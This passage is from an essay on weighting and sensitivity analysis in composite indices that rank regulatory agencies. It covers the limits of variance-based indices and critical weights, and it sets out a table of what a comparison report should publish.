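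These indices depend on which options the analyst includes. A wider range of weights would give weights a larger share, and an option that nobody lists has no influence. Paruolo and colleagues call such analysis "invasive" because the analyst has to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. The EPA's seven wins out of eight, like its 87% of weight sets, are not a probability, because adding similar methods that favour it would raise the proportion of wins.

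The usual calculation also assumes that the inputs vary independently. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for one measure. The total index cannot be smaller than the first-order index when inputs are independent, and the paper attributes this result to correlations between its measures. Weights aren't independent either, because they must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. Treating the whole set of weights as a single choice, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

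### What to publish

Readers should be able to repeat the comparison and see which of their disagreements with it would change the result. Anderson-Samways and colleagues provide much of what this requires. They link to full spreadsheets for agencies and individual regulations, print the instructions they gave the raters, and show how many variables each agency has data for. But they do not defend the equal weights or test how much the overall ranking depends on them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which compares how countries govern AI, goes further on testing. Its methodology includes an assessment of missing data, modelling choices and sensitivity to individual indicators.

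For a comparison of precedents, the report should include the following:

| Item | What readers need |
|---|---|
| Scores with reasons | The original value in every cell, the evidence behind it, the raters' separate scores and any gaps |
| Reliability | An agreement figure for each dimension, with its interval and the raw counts |
| Weights with their source | Who chose them, for what purpose, which improvements they compared and what ranges they would accept |
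| Critical weights | The weight at which each challenger overtakes the leader, and how the other weights adjust |
| First-place shares | The share for each precedent, its central weights, how the analyst drew the weights and any agreed order or limits |
| Choices that change the verdict | Each change to the weights, scores, scaling or method that puts another precedent first, including combinations |

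The analyst should report the last item next to the headline result, in words that readers can use without the tables. For the three agencies, the analyst could write that the EPA leads with equal weights, but that the Federal Reserve overtakes it if risk assessment gets more than 0.47 of the weight. The analyst should add that the Federal Reserve also leads if the comparison omits intensity and uncertainty, keeps min-max scaling and counts the bank capital rule in full.
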